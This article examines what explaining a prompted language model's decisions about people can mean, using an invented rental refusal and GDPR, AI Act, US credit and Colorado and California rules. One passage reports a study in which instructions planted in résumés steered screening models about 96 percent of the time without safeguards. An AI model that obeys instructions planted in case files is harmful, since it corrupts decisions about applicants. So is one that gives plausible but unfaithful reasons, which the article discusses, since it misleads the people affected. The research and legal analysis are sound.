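# Explaining decisions made by a prompted foundation model: what disclosure of the "logic involved" can mean

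## What a prompted decision system is and what can cause its decisions

A prompted decision system is a general-purpose AI model that decides cases about people by following written instructions, without having been trained for that kind of decision. The model is usually a large language model, a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to continue or answer the text it is given. It is also called a "foundation model" because many applications are built on the same one. Employers use such systems to screen job applicants, and a shop or an insurer can use one to settle refunds and claims. People who are refused often have a legal right to an explanation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for instance, refers to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

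A prompted system has no scoring formula written for the decision, so it is not obvious what counts as its "logic". Explaining a refusal requires first identifying the system's parts and defining what it means for one of them to be the cause.

### The parts of the system

The provider is the company that trains the model and usually hosts it. Training fixes the model's billions of numerical parameters before anyone applies, and every customer uses the same parameters. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system to make decisions about people. When the provider hosts the model, the deployer sees only the text that goes in and the text that comes out.

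The deployer's main contribution is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each case. Many deployers also use retrieval, which automatically searches a document store, such as a staff handbook or a file of past decisions, and adds passages from it to the model's input. The model also receives the case file, which might hold an application form, payslips and references. This file can be large. One rental application form surveyed for the University of Sydney's *algorithms now assess rental applications* (2026) had about 50 data fields, some about lifestyle.

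Instructions, passages and the case file all reach the model as text, and the boundaries between them are weaker than a deployer might expect, so a sentence in the case file can act as an instruction as well as evidence. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested résumé-screening systems by planting instructions to the model in some of the résumés. Without safeguards, about 96 percent of the planted instructions succeeded. Clear permission rules and markings around the applicant's text reduced that to below 6 percent.

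After the model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, the software draws one according to its sampling settings. One of these settings, temperature, controls how often the software draws a fragment other than the most likely one. Because the draw is random, the same file can be refused on one run and accepted on the next. The useful measure is therefore the refusal rate, the share of repeated runs on the same input that end in refusal.

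Finally, code or a person acts on the output. *Tenant Application Screening*, a case study from RICS, the surveyors' professional body, reports that tenant screening tools mostly return a risk score or a traffic-light rating, which a property manager then interprets. This last stage can change the outcome even if everything before it stays the same. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, one model's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100. When asked for a yes-or-no decision, the same model shortlisted both versions every time. Code that rejects scores below 65 would therefore, on average, have turned away a résumé that the model shortlisted. The cutoff that best matched each model's own shortlisting ranged from 53 to 73 across four models, so a score of 60 can correspond to shortlisting by one model and rejection by another.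 Roy and colleagues conclude that fitness for use belongs to the configured system and not to the model alone, and the same is true of the causes of a decision.

### A scorecard for comparison

Lenders have long used credit scorecards, whose logic a clerk can read off a sheet of paper. To build one, analysts divide each characteristic into bands and compare how common each band is among people who repaid and people who defaulted. They then use a logistic regression, an equation of fixed form, to give each characteristic a weight, and convert the results into points.

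Poretschkin (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, presents an example scorecard built from 150,000 public credit records. An applicant who has never paid 30 to 59 days late gets 8 points on that item, one who has done so once gets −13, and one who has done so more often gets −29. Monthly income adds between −4 and 5 points. One late payment therefore lowers the score by 21 points, while moving from the lowest income band to the highest raises it by only 9. Since every 20 points double the odds of repayment on the card's scale, one late payment cuts those odds by slightly more than half. Anyone with the card can calculate this effect, which is the same for every applicant.

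Poretschkin grades systems by how much of their operation comes from data. In a logistic regression, people choose the form of the equation and the data determine only its coefficients. In deep networks and large language models, the data also shape the features the network uses to represent its input. Such a model has no single line that sets how many points a late payment is worth. The deployer writes a word such as "reliable" in the prompt, but its meaning comes from the model, and a late payment may count for more when the applicant also has a gap in employment.

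A deployer who cannot interpret a model's weights can still change one item in the file, run the system again and count the refusals to test whether that item affects the decision. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR*, therefore goes too far in concluding that a right to explanation is feasible only where the model is interpretable. Douglas is right that after-the-fact methods only approximate what a complex model does, whereas one can trace a simple decision tree step by step, but an explanation can also draw on tests like this one.

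### A refused rental application

The following case is invented, and all its figures are illustrative. A lettings agency uses a hosted model to decide applications for flats. In the system prompt it instructs the model to apply the agency's handbook and to refuse if the income test fails, if rent is unpaid, if documents are missing, or if the applicant "does not appear reliable overall". Retrieval adds three passages from the handbook:

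- P1 sets the income test: income must be at least 2.5 times the rent.
- P2 is an example that restates the same rule.
- P3 deals with late payments.

The applicant earns 2.3 times the rent, once paid rent late but in full, and has an eight-month gap in employment. The model outputs "refuse".

The refusal might have come from the income test, the late payment, the employment gap, or some combination of them. The income test is the most obvious candidate, because it is the only criterion with a number and the applicant falls short of it. But that number is in the handbook, not the prompt, so if retrieval had missed P1 and P2, the model would have had to supply its own ratio. The late payment fits none of the specific grounds, since the applicant owes nothing, but P3 draws attention to it. No listed rule covers the employment gap. The model could still consider it under "reliable overall",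 and the agency has not stated anywhere how many months out of work make a person unreliable.

### Cause as the result of an intervention

Here, a part of the input or system is a cause if changing it alone changes the refusal rate. If *R(x)* is the refusal rate on the original input and *R(x′)* is the rate after changing only one part of it, the effect of that part is *R(x)* − *R(x′)*. Suppose the agency runs the application 20 times and gets 18 refusals, then raises the income in the file to 2.6 times the rent and gets 7 refusals in another 20 runs. The refusal rate falls from 90% to 35%, so the income shortfall is a cause with an effect of 55 percentage points.

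*Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) describes David Lewis's similar definition for events that involve chance, in which one event depends causally on another if the first would have been much less likely without the second. In Lewis's example, a bomb is wired to a Geiger counter, and a dial sets how likely the bomb is to go off. If someone turns the dial up and the bomb explodes, they have caused the explosion, even though it might have happened anyway. Similarly, up to 7 of the 18 refusals in the rental figures might have happened at the higher income too, and the counts do not show whether the applicant's refusal was one of them.

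The decisions recorded for past cases in a prompt can change a model's decision on a new one. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, gave a model a written refund policy, a customer's request and three similar past cases. The customer had played a game for three hours, one hour over the limit for a guaranteed refund, and complained that an update had removed an advertised feature. The model approved the request in none of six runs when each past case was marked "DENY", and in all six when each was marked "APPROVE". The policy, the request and the facts of the past cases stayed the same, so the recorded decisions caused the difference. Across 65 requests, the same switch raised the approval rate by about 42 percentage points on average. But Yao and colleagues had chosen close calls, so the figure does not carry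 over to applications that any reader of the policy would decide the same way.

Changing a part is different from observing what usually accompanies it. Suppose the agency's records show that it refuses most applicants with employment gaps. If people with gaps also tend to earn less, their lower income may be causing the refusals instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of a barometer, whose reading is correlated with storms, although setting the needle by hand doesn't affect the weather. A proper intervention is "surgical", meaning it changes the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause.

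Deleting P1 removes its content, but it also shortens the input and moves P2 to the top, and position alone can affect the decision. In tests on hiring, lending and medical triage, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found that models favoured first-listed candidates by as much as any demographic effect they measured. By contrast, all four models that Roy and colleagues tested picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. The direction of the effect evidently depends on the model and the task. A careful tester would therefore replace P1 with a neutral passage of similar length instead of deleting it.

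The result also depends on the replacement value. Raising the income from 2.3 to 2.4 times the rent might change nothing, while raising it to 2.6 changes a great deal. Even ordinary credit-scoring models have this dependence. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, describe a simulated applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53 percent of the available revolving credit. When the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, the delinquency accounted for the largest share of the score gap. When the comparison was limited to those with more similar payment histories, credit use accounted for the largest share, although the applicant's record and the model were the same. A causal explanation of a refusal is therefore incomplete unless it includes the alternative, as in "2.3 instead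 of 2.6".

### When two causes hide each other

Changing one part at a time can miss a cause altogether. An event is overdetermined if it has several causes, each sufficient without the others. As *Representation in large language models* (2025) explains, taking one of them away leaves the outcome as it was, even though both played a part. The standard example is a victim whom several assassins shoot at the same moment. P1 and P2 can stand in the same relation, because either passage gives the model the income rule. The counts might look like this, with P3 and the rest of the input unchanged:

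| Handbook passages in the input | Refusals in 20 runs (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| P1 and P2 | 18 |
| P2 only | 18 |
| P1 only | 17 |
| neither | 6 |

A tester who removed the passages one at a time would find almost no effect and might report that the income rule was irrelevant, but removing both together shows that it is relevant.

The remedy is to hold the other factors fixed at values other than their actual ones. With P2 absent, adding P1 raises refusals from 6 to 17, so P1 is a cause after all. A parallel comparison shows that P2 is also a cause. Many philosophical accounts of causation work roughly this way, and *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) treats both events as actual causes in such cases.

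*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example of the problem. An input X, either 0 or 1, passes to two internal components, A and B, which both copy it, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. A description that mentions only A and one that mentions only B both predict every output correctly, so observing inputs and outputs cannot distinguish between them. Setting A to 1 while X is 0 makes the output 1, which the description that mentions only B cannot explain. Finding the right intervention is easy with two components, but it is an open problem in large networks, and this kind of redundancy is common in neural networks.

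Credit data show the same effect numerically. Sudjianto and Burakov consider two duplicate records of one delinquency. The delinquency is informative, but each record adds nothing once the other is known. They also construct the reverse case, in which two characteristics are informative only in combination and their separate contributions add up to twice the true total. Averaging over the orders in which the items are revealed assigns each duplicate half the contribution, but this is a rule for dividing the contribution between them.

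A backup cause is even harder to detect. Suppose the agency raises the income to 2.6 and still counts 18 refusals, because the applicant now fails on reliability due to the employment gap. The gap may have contributed to the original refusal, or it may have mattered only once the income problem was gone. The refusal counts are the same either way. In both cases, a letter that mentions only income would lead the applicant to find a better-paid job and then be refused again.

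### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful when it reports what actually caused the decision, and plausible when a reader finds it convincing. Herrera (2025) stresses in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, a survey of explanation methods for language models, that an explanation can have one property without the other. Herrera ties faithfulness to the model's internal reasoning process, which is a stricter standard than matching the causes found by changing the inputs. A third property is truthfulness, which is agreement with the facts. Suppose the agency writes, "Your income is below 2.5 times the rent." The sentence is true, and most people would find it a sensible reason. But it is unfaithful if, because of the employment gap, the refusal rate would have been the same at any income.

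Language models can easily write plausible explanations, because fluent, reasonable text is what they produce best. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, writes about models that explain human choices, but the argument applies equally to models that explain their own. A system that predicts a choice and another that only narrates it can together produce a convincing account that has no link to the source of the choice. Wang therefore proposes comparing an explanation with what such a narrator could have written. Someone who knew only the handbook, the file and the word "refuse" could have written the agency's sentence about income, so the sentence's plausibility is not evidence that income caused the refusal.

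### Three questions an explanation may answer

People who ask for an explanation may want to know how the system works in general, why it reached this decision, or whether the decision was justified. A general account of the agency's system would describe the model, the prompt and the handbook, and would be the same for every applicant. An account of this refusal has to identify which of many possible causes made the difference. The definition of cause is broad enough to include the provider's training data and the agency's decision to use a model at all. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Queen's failure to water a neighbour's flowers contributes as much to their death as the gardener's failure does, but people name the gardener because watering was the gardener's job. An applicant will usually want to hear about the items in the file and the rules the agency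 applied to them.

Whether the refusal was justified is a separate question. The handbook may fully support refusing an applicant whose income is 2.3 times the rent, even if the employment gap caused the model's answer. Or the income rule may have caused the refusal and still be unfair or unlawful. Sending the applicant a copy of the handbook answers the general question. If a manager then checks the income against P1 and upholds the refusal, the agency has also shown that the refusal was justified, at least by its own rules, but the applicant may still not know what caused it.

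## What the law requires an explanation to contain

The lettings agency could send the refused applicant its handbook, an account of what caused the refusal, or a manager's confirmation that the rules support it. Where the applicant lives and the kind of decision determine which of these the agency must send. EU data protection law is the natural starting point because the EU's highest court has ruled on what "the logic involved" means.

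### The dispute over a right to explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), the person can also ask the controller for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. In the rental example, this is the agency.

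A decision can fall under Article 22 even if a manager signs it. In a 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is an automated decision if another company draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. By the same reasoning, a model's recommendation to refuse could count as the decision if managers nearly always follow it.

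Neither article contains the word "explanation". It appears in Recital 71, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide the interpretation of the GDPR but do not create obligations alone. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR therefore gives no right to have a particular decision explained. They pointed out that Articles 13 and 14 use the same phrase, "the logic involved", for the notice an organisation gives when it obtains someone's data. No decision has been made at that stage, so they read the phrase as meaning how the system works in general. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year that information is meaningful only if the person can use it, and that nobody can contest a decision without understanding it. The agency's handbook and a general description of its model might be enough on the first view, but on the second the applicant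 needs to learn something about this refusal.

### A refused phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union decided the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract. A mobile operator had refused the contract to a customer, CK, because the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her finances as insufficient in an automated assessment. CK complained, and the Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the logic involved. The company went to court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK her score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but this did not let her understand how it had calculated the score.

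The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then declined to act. It considered that the company had already met its obligation, although the company had added nothing since the ruling. CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court now had to determine exactly what the company should hand over. It appointed an expert, who listed a minimum:

- the personal data about CK that the company had processed to form each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
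- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the company had assigned to CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

So that CK could check the answer, the expert also called for a list of the scores that the company had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. CK had good reason to check, because the company had given her information showing a very good credit standing, while the actual assessment had led the operator to doubt that she could pay €10 a month.

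A lender with a credit scorecard could supply all four items on a few sheets of paper, but the lettings agency has no scoring formula and could supply only the first. If the Court of Justice had made the expert's list the legal minimum, no prompted decision system could have met it.

### What the Court decided

The Court did not adopt the list. It began with the wording of Article 15(1)(h), which varies between the official languages. The Dutch word for "meaningful" suggests that the information should be useful, and the Romanian word suggests that it should be relevant. The English and German words suggest, in part, that it should be intelligible. The Court treated these senses as complementary. For "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words that translate as "procedure" and "principles", and the Court included both in its definition.

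The Court then reasoned from the purpose of the right. People who do not understand the reasons for a decision cannot effectively express a view on it or contest it, so the rights in Article 22 would be less useful without an explanation. The Court concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives a "genuine right to an explanation" of both how the decision-making mechanism works and the result it produced for the person concerned. This settles the main point of the 2017 dispute in favour of Selbst and Powles.

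The controller has to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. The Court added several points about how a controller can meet or miss this standard:

- Sending a complex mathematical formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible.
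- The person must be able to understand which of their data the controller used.
- Complexity does not relieve the controller of the duty to explain.
- For profiling like that in CK's case, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

CK was refused despite a good score, and the Court also addressed this contradiction. Checking whether personal data are correct falls under the general right of access to those data, not under the right to an explanation. But if the "actual" assessment differed from the result the company had reported, it had to explain the difference, including how it had reached the actual result. A controller therefore cannot satisfy Article 15(1)(h) by describing a calculation other than the one that produced the decision.

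### Applying the judgment without a formula

Dun & Bradstreet had a calculation and did not want to reveal it. The lettings agency could reveal everything it holds and still not know why the model refused. The Court did not address a controller in that position. Its refusal to accept complexity as an excuse suggests that the agency would still owe an explanation, but the Court did not say how the agency could obtain one.

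Disclosing the system prompt and the handbook alone does not satisfy the Court's phrase "actually applied", because they show which principles the agency told the model to apply but not whether the model applied them. The phrase therefore requires a faithful explanation, not just a plausible one.

Giving the applicant the system prompt, the three handbook passages, the case file and the model's full output would not solve this problem either. These documents would amount to something close to the step-by-step description that the Court found insufficient, and the applicant would have to work out from them what had affected the decision.

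It is also harder to identify the data that the controller "used" with a prompted model than with a scorecard. If a scorecard has no line for employment gaps, the controller did not use them. A prompted model receives the whole file, so in one sense the controller uses every field on the application form. Listing every field would be accurate but would not show the applicant what to contest. A narrower sense, which counts an item as used only if it affected the answer, fits the purpose of the right better. The Court did not have to choose between these senses, because in CK's case the scoring company had already selected the factors.

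The passage about variations in the data is the most useful for a deployer, because it requires no knowledge of the model's internal workings. The agency can change the income in the file and run the system again. Because the output varies from run to run, the agency has to report the result as a change in likelihood. Based on the illustrative counts given earlier, it could write that an income of 2.6 times the rent would probably have led to acceptance, but not that it certainly would have.

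This passage does not guarantee that a court will accept such an explanation, because the Court wrote only that the Vienna court "could" accept one, and it was discussing a conventional credit profile. A statement about a single change can also mislead when either of two causes is enough to produce the decision, as might be true of the income shortfall and the employment gap, because changing one alone would not alter the outcome.

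### Trade secrets

EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is secret, its secrecy gives it commercial value, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A deployer that has spent months refining a system prompt could claim that the prompt qualifies. Austrian law went further and, as a rule, denied people access to their data if access would compromise a business or trade secret.

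The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR does not permit such a general exclusion. A controller that considers information protected must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the list of scores that the expert had requested. The balancing may limit what the person receives, but it should not lead to a refusal to provide any information.

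The rental agency therefore cannot reply only that its prompt is confidential. An authority could read the full prompt and decide that the applicant needs only a description of the criteria. An explanation based on changes to the data would reveal even less about the prompt, since it would tell the applicant how a different income would have affected the decision but not how the instructions were worded.

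### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to explanation, which also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of an AI system. According to *Article 86*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except the critical infrastructure systems in point 2. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give that person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

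Suppose a model recommends refusing a loan, and a bank employee agrees and gives the applicant's income as the reason. Income is then a main element of the employee's decision. But the model may have recommended refusal because of a gap in employment, and the employee might have approved the loan without that recommendation. An explanation of the system's role should at least disclose that the employee followed a recommendation. Article 86 does not specify whether the deployer must also explain what caused the recommendation, but it is hard to see how an explanation of the system's role could be meaningful without that.

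Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also provides that the Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, apart from two articles. A person refused by a fully automated system would therefore normally rely on the GDPR, while Article 86 matters most when a human decision-maker uses the model's output. Annex III covers recruitment, creditworthiness and eligibility for public benefits, but it does not list private lettings. The refused tenant could probably invoke Article 86 only by arguing that the agency's system assesses creditworthiness.

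It is less clear when people can start using the right. The Act's original general start date was 2 August 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu gives that date for Article 86. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the duties for high-risk systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027. Those duties are in Chapter III of the Act, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX, among the remedies. If the postponement covers only Chapter III, the right to explanation has applied since August 2026.

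A deployer could argue for the later date because Article 6, which determines when a system counts as high-risk, is also in Chapter III. If Article 6 does not yet apply to the systems in Annex III, there may be no high-risk systems for Article 86 to cover. The earlier date fits the layout of the Act better, but the answer depends on the wording of the amended Article 113, which sets the start dates. Preparing for the earlier date is less risky for a deployer.

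### Specific reasons in US credit law

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but lenders there have had to explain credit refusals for decades. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to state the specific principal reasons for an adverse decision. A lender cannot simply refer to its internal standards or tell the applicant that their score was too low. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must disclose the real reason even if the applicant would not see its connection with creditworthiness. The commentary also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

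The commentary describes how a lender with a points system can select the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. The factors with the largest shortfalls are the principal reasons. On the scorecard described earlier, one late payment scores −13. If people who narrowly passed averaged 4 points on that item (an illustrative figure), the shortfall is 17 points. Income adds between −4 and 5 points, so its shortfall cannot exceed 9, and the late payment ranks first.

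A prompted model does not award points factor by factor, so a lender cannot do this subtraction. The commentary allows other methods that give substantially similar results. Changed-input tests are an obvious candidate, but it is an open question whether they qualify, because they measure how the refusal rate responds to a specific change rather than how far the applicant falls short of other applicants.

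The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, stated in a 2022 circular that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. In a second circular, in 2023, the bureau warned lenders against choosing the nearest item from a sample checklist when that item does not reflect the actual reason. The bureau can withdraw such guidance, as it did with dozens of documents in May 2025, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B.

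The required statement can still be uninformative. Under the commentary, a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short or how long it should have been. The rules also apply only to credit, and a tenancy is not usually credit. A landlord who rejects an applicant because of a credit report has duties under another statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, but these mainly concern the source of the report and the applicant's right to dispute it.

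### Colorado's law and draft rules

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* extends the idea of principal reasons well beyond credit. It covers employment, education, lending, insurance, health care, public benefits and home leases, and replaces a broader 2024 AI law that never took effect. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Polk, *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, the new act omits the old one's mandatory risk-management programmes and impact assessments and concentrates on disclosure.

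The act applies when an automated system's output "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. After an adverse decision, the deployer has 30 days to provide a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. The deployer must also tell the person how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of the personal data. The person can ask to correct inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, have a human reconsider the decision.

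This disclosure duty does not mention reasons. The requirement to give them comes from the *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, a draft that the Colorado Department of Law published on 11 August 2026. Under the draft, the deployer must describe the principal reasons specifically and accurately. As in federal credit law, a reference to internal standards or policies is not enough. If a reason rests on an inference about the person, the deployer must identify the inference and the data behind it. It must also disclose any risk score that contributed to a principal reason and any factor that led to automatic denial.

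In the rental case, the model might have treated the eight-month employment gap as a sign that the applicant was unreliable. The agency would then have to disclose that the model inferred unreliability from the gap. Writing "Does not appear reliable overall" would not be enough. But the agency can't tell from the prompt or the word "refuse" that the model made this inference.

Under the draft, a deployer does not comply if it cannot explain how the system materially influenced the decision or used the person's data, or if it cannot accurately explain the principal reasons. *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, concludes that employers could not use a tool whose vendor cannot produce the principal reasons behind an individual output. That goes slightly too far, because an employer might establish the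 reasons through its own tests. But the employer would still need some evidence, because an explanation that merely sounds right would not meet the accuracy requirement.

The provider may not have to help the agency explain a decision. The Colorado act requires developers to give deployers the information they reasonably need for their disclosures, and the August draft adds that developers should explain, as appropriate, how to determine the primary factors behind an output. These duties apply only if the system was marketed, configured, contracted or licensed for consequential decisions. A provider that sells a general-purpose model and forbids such uses could argue that it has no such duty to the agency. The agency would still be responsible for the explanation because it set up the model to decide on tenancies.

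The reasons that the draft treats as specific do not always help the applicant much. One of its examples accepts "credit score and length of employment" as a sufficient statement of reasons. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student whose comment to the department appears in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, objects that naming a category of data does not tell people what to investigate. An applicant who learns that the system counted four months of relevant experience against a requirement of twelve can challenge the record, the requirement or its application, which is not possible for someone who learns only that "employment information" played a role. Other examples in the draft are better, such as a sample letter refusing a housing grant that gives the income limit of $75,000.

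These provisions may still change. The department issued a revised interim draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* gives 1 January 2027 as both the deadline for final rules and the date the act takes effect. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, writes for the US Chamber of Commerce that several provisions of the interim draft go beyond the statute. The same objection could be made to the requirement to give principal reasons, because the act does not list them among the contents of the disclosure. However, the act does tell the attorney general to clarify those contents.

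Crenshaw also criticises the interim draft for presuming that a system influenced a decision if its output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it matched the outcome. Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer might have reached the same conclusion independently. Crenshaw is right about causation, since agreement with the model does not show that the decision-maker would have decided differently without it. But the deployer can rebut the presumption, for instance with evidence of an independent review, and is far better placed than the applicant to hold that evidence.

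It is also uncertain whether the act can currently be enforced. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement is suspended because the AI company xAI sued in April 2026. That suit challenged the 2024 law, which the legislature has since replaced, so it is doubtful that a deployer could rely on a suspension. The department appears to expect to enforce the act, since, according to Crenshaw, it promises in its cover letter to the interim draft to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt.

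### California's right of access

California's regulations on automated decisions also apply from 1 January 2027. They cover fewer organisations and systems than Colorado's act, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*. They apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue or the personal information of 100,000 consumers or households. The system must also "substantially replace" human decision-making. A business falls outside the rules if a person who understands the output reviews it alongside other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Colorado's act could still apply despite such a review, because a system that only assists a decision can still materially influence it.

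Where the California rules apply, people can ask for the specific purpose of the system, how it processed their information to generate the output, what that output was, and how the business used it. The information about processing includes the parameters behind the output, which for a scorecard could be the points and the cutoff. A prompted model's numerical parameters would mean nothing to an applicant, so a useful answer would have to describe the criteria and the data that affected the result. This is close to the explanation the Court of Justice required, though California frames it as access to information rather than a statement of principal reasons.

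With some exceptions, the business must also let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the business must describe the opt-out and the alternative process in a notice before it uses the system. Colorado requires only a general notice at that stage and requires the details after an adverse decision.

### Six tests for an explanation

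No single law imposes all of these tests in the same form, and not every law in the table would apply to the agency in the rental example. The last column shows how each test would apply to that example, using illustrative figures.

| Test | Where it comes from | What it means for the rental refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Which data were used | GDPR, as interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*; Colorado and California on request | Name the items that affected the answer, such as income or the employment gap, and not just "your application form" |
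| What was actually applied | GDPR, as interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*; in part, Article 86 (the system's role) and California (how it processed the data) | Describe the criteria that shaped this result, including any that the handbook does not contain |
| Main reasons | US credit law; Colorado's August draft; Article 86 ("main elements") | State whether the income shortfall, the late payment, the gap or a combination led to the refusal |
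| What would have changed the result | A possible way to satisfy the GDPR; not a general requirement in the other laws | "At 2.6 times the rent instead of 2.3, refusals fell from 18 to 7 in 20 runs" |
| Intelligibility | GDPR; Article 86; Colorado | Use a short text that the applicant can follow without knowing how a language model works |
| Accuracy | GDPR ("actually applied"); US credit law; Colorado's August draft | Do not give income as the reason if the employment gap caused the refusal |

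## Recording a decision so that it can be run again

Accuracy is the hardest of these tests for the lettings agency to meet, because it requires evidence of what caused the refusal. Changed-input tests can supply that evidence only if everything except the altered item is the same as on the day of the refusal. A month later, the handbook may have a new edition, a colleague may have reworded the system prompt, and the provider may have replaced the model. The agency therefore has to save everything that went into the decision at the time it decides.

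### What to store

| Item | In the rental case | Why a rerun needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The dated version name that the provider returns with the answer | A general name such as "latest" may lead to a different model next month |
| Full prompt | The system prompt as sent, with the markings around the applicant's text | A saved template lacks whatever the software filled in |
| Retrieval | The search query, passages P1, P2 and P3 in that order, and the edition of the handbook | The same query may find other passages after an update |
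| Case file | The text that the model received, along with the original documents | Software that converts a scanned payslip to text can misread a digit |
| Settings | Temperature, length limit and any other option the agency set | The same input can have a different refusal rate under other settings |
| Raw output | The complete response, before any code processes it | The agency's database may keep only "refuse" |
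| Later steps | The code's version and cutoff; who reviewed the output, when, what they read and what they changed | The final decision may differ from the model's answer |

Giving the model passages P1, P2 and P3 again repeats the decision as it happened, while repeating the query also tests the search, which might now miss P1.

Technical logs tend to omit the human part of the last row. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions are insufficient where people work with a system, because many failures come from how they delegate to it and oversee it. The privacy professionals' association IAPP similarly treats a named reviewer with defined authority and a record of events as evidence of oversight, but not an organisational chart. Colorado's interim draft rules give deployers a practical reason to keep such a record. Crenshaw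 notes that a deployer can use contemporaneous evidence to rebut the presumption that a system influenced a decision, but that a manager's recollection months later would not qualify.

### Why identical input can give different output

Even with a perfect record, running a decision again can produce a different answer. The model gives each possible next fragment of text a score *z*, and the software draws a fragment with a probability proportional to *e*^(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. Suppose a model answers with a single word and, at a temperature of 1, refuses an application 80% of the time. Halving the temperature squares the odds of refusal, from 4:1 to 16:1, which raises the refusal rate for the same application to 94%. A refusal rate therefore means little without the temperature at which it was measured.

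Output can vary even at a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the most likely fragment. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that engineers gave a large open-weight model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 fragments. At the next one, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

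The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store such numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect a sum. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1. According to Thinking Machines, the order varies because the software adds numbers differently depending on how many customers' requests the server processes together, which depends on traffic. Thinking Machines rejects the common theory that the order varies because a chip's parallel processors finish at unpredictable times, since repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip gave exactly the same result each time. When two fragments are almost equally likely, the tiny difference in the sums can reverse their ranking, and the texts diverge from there.

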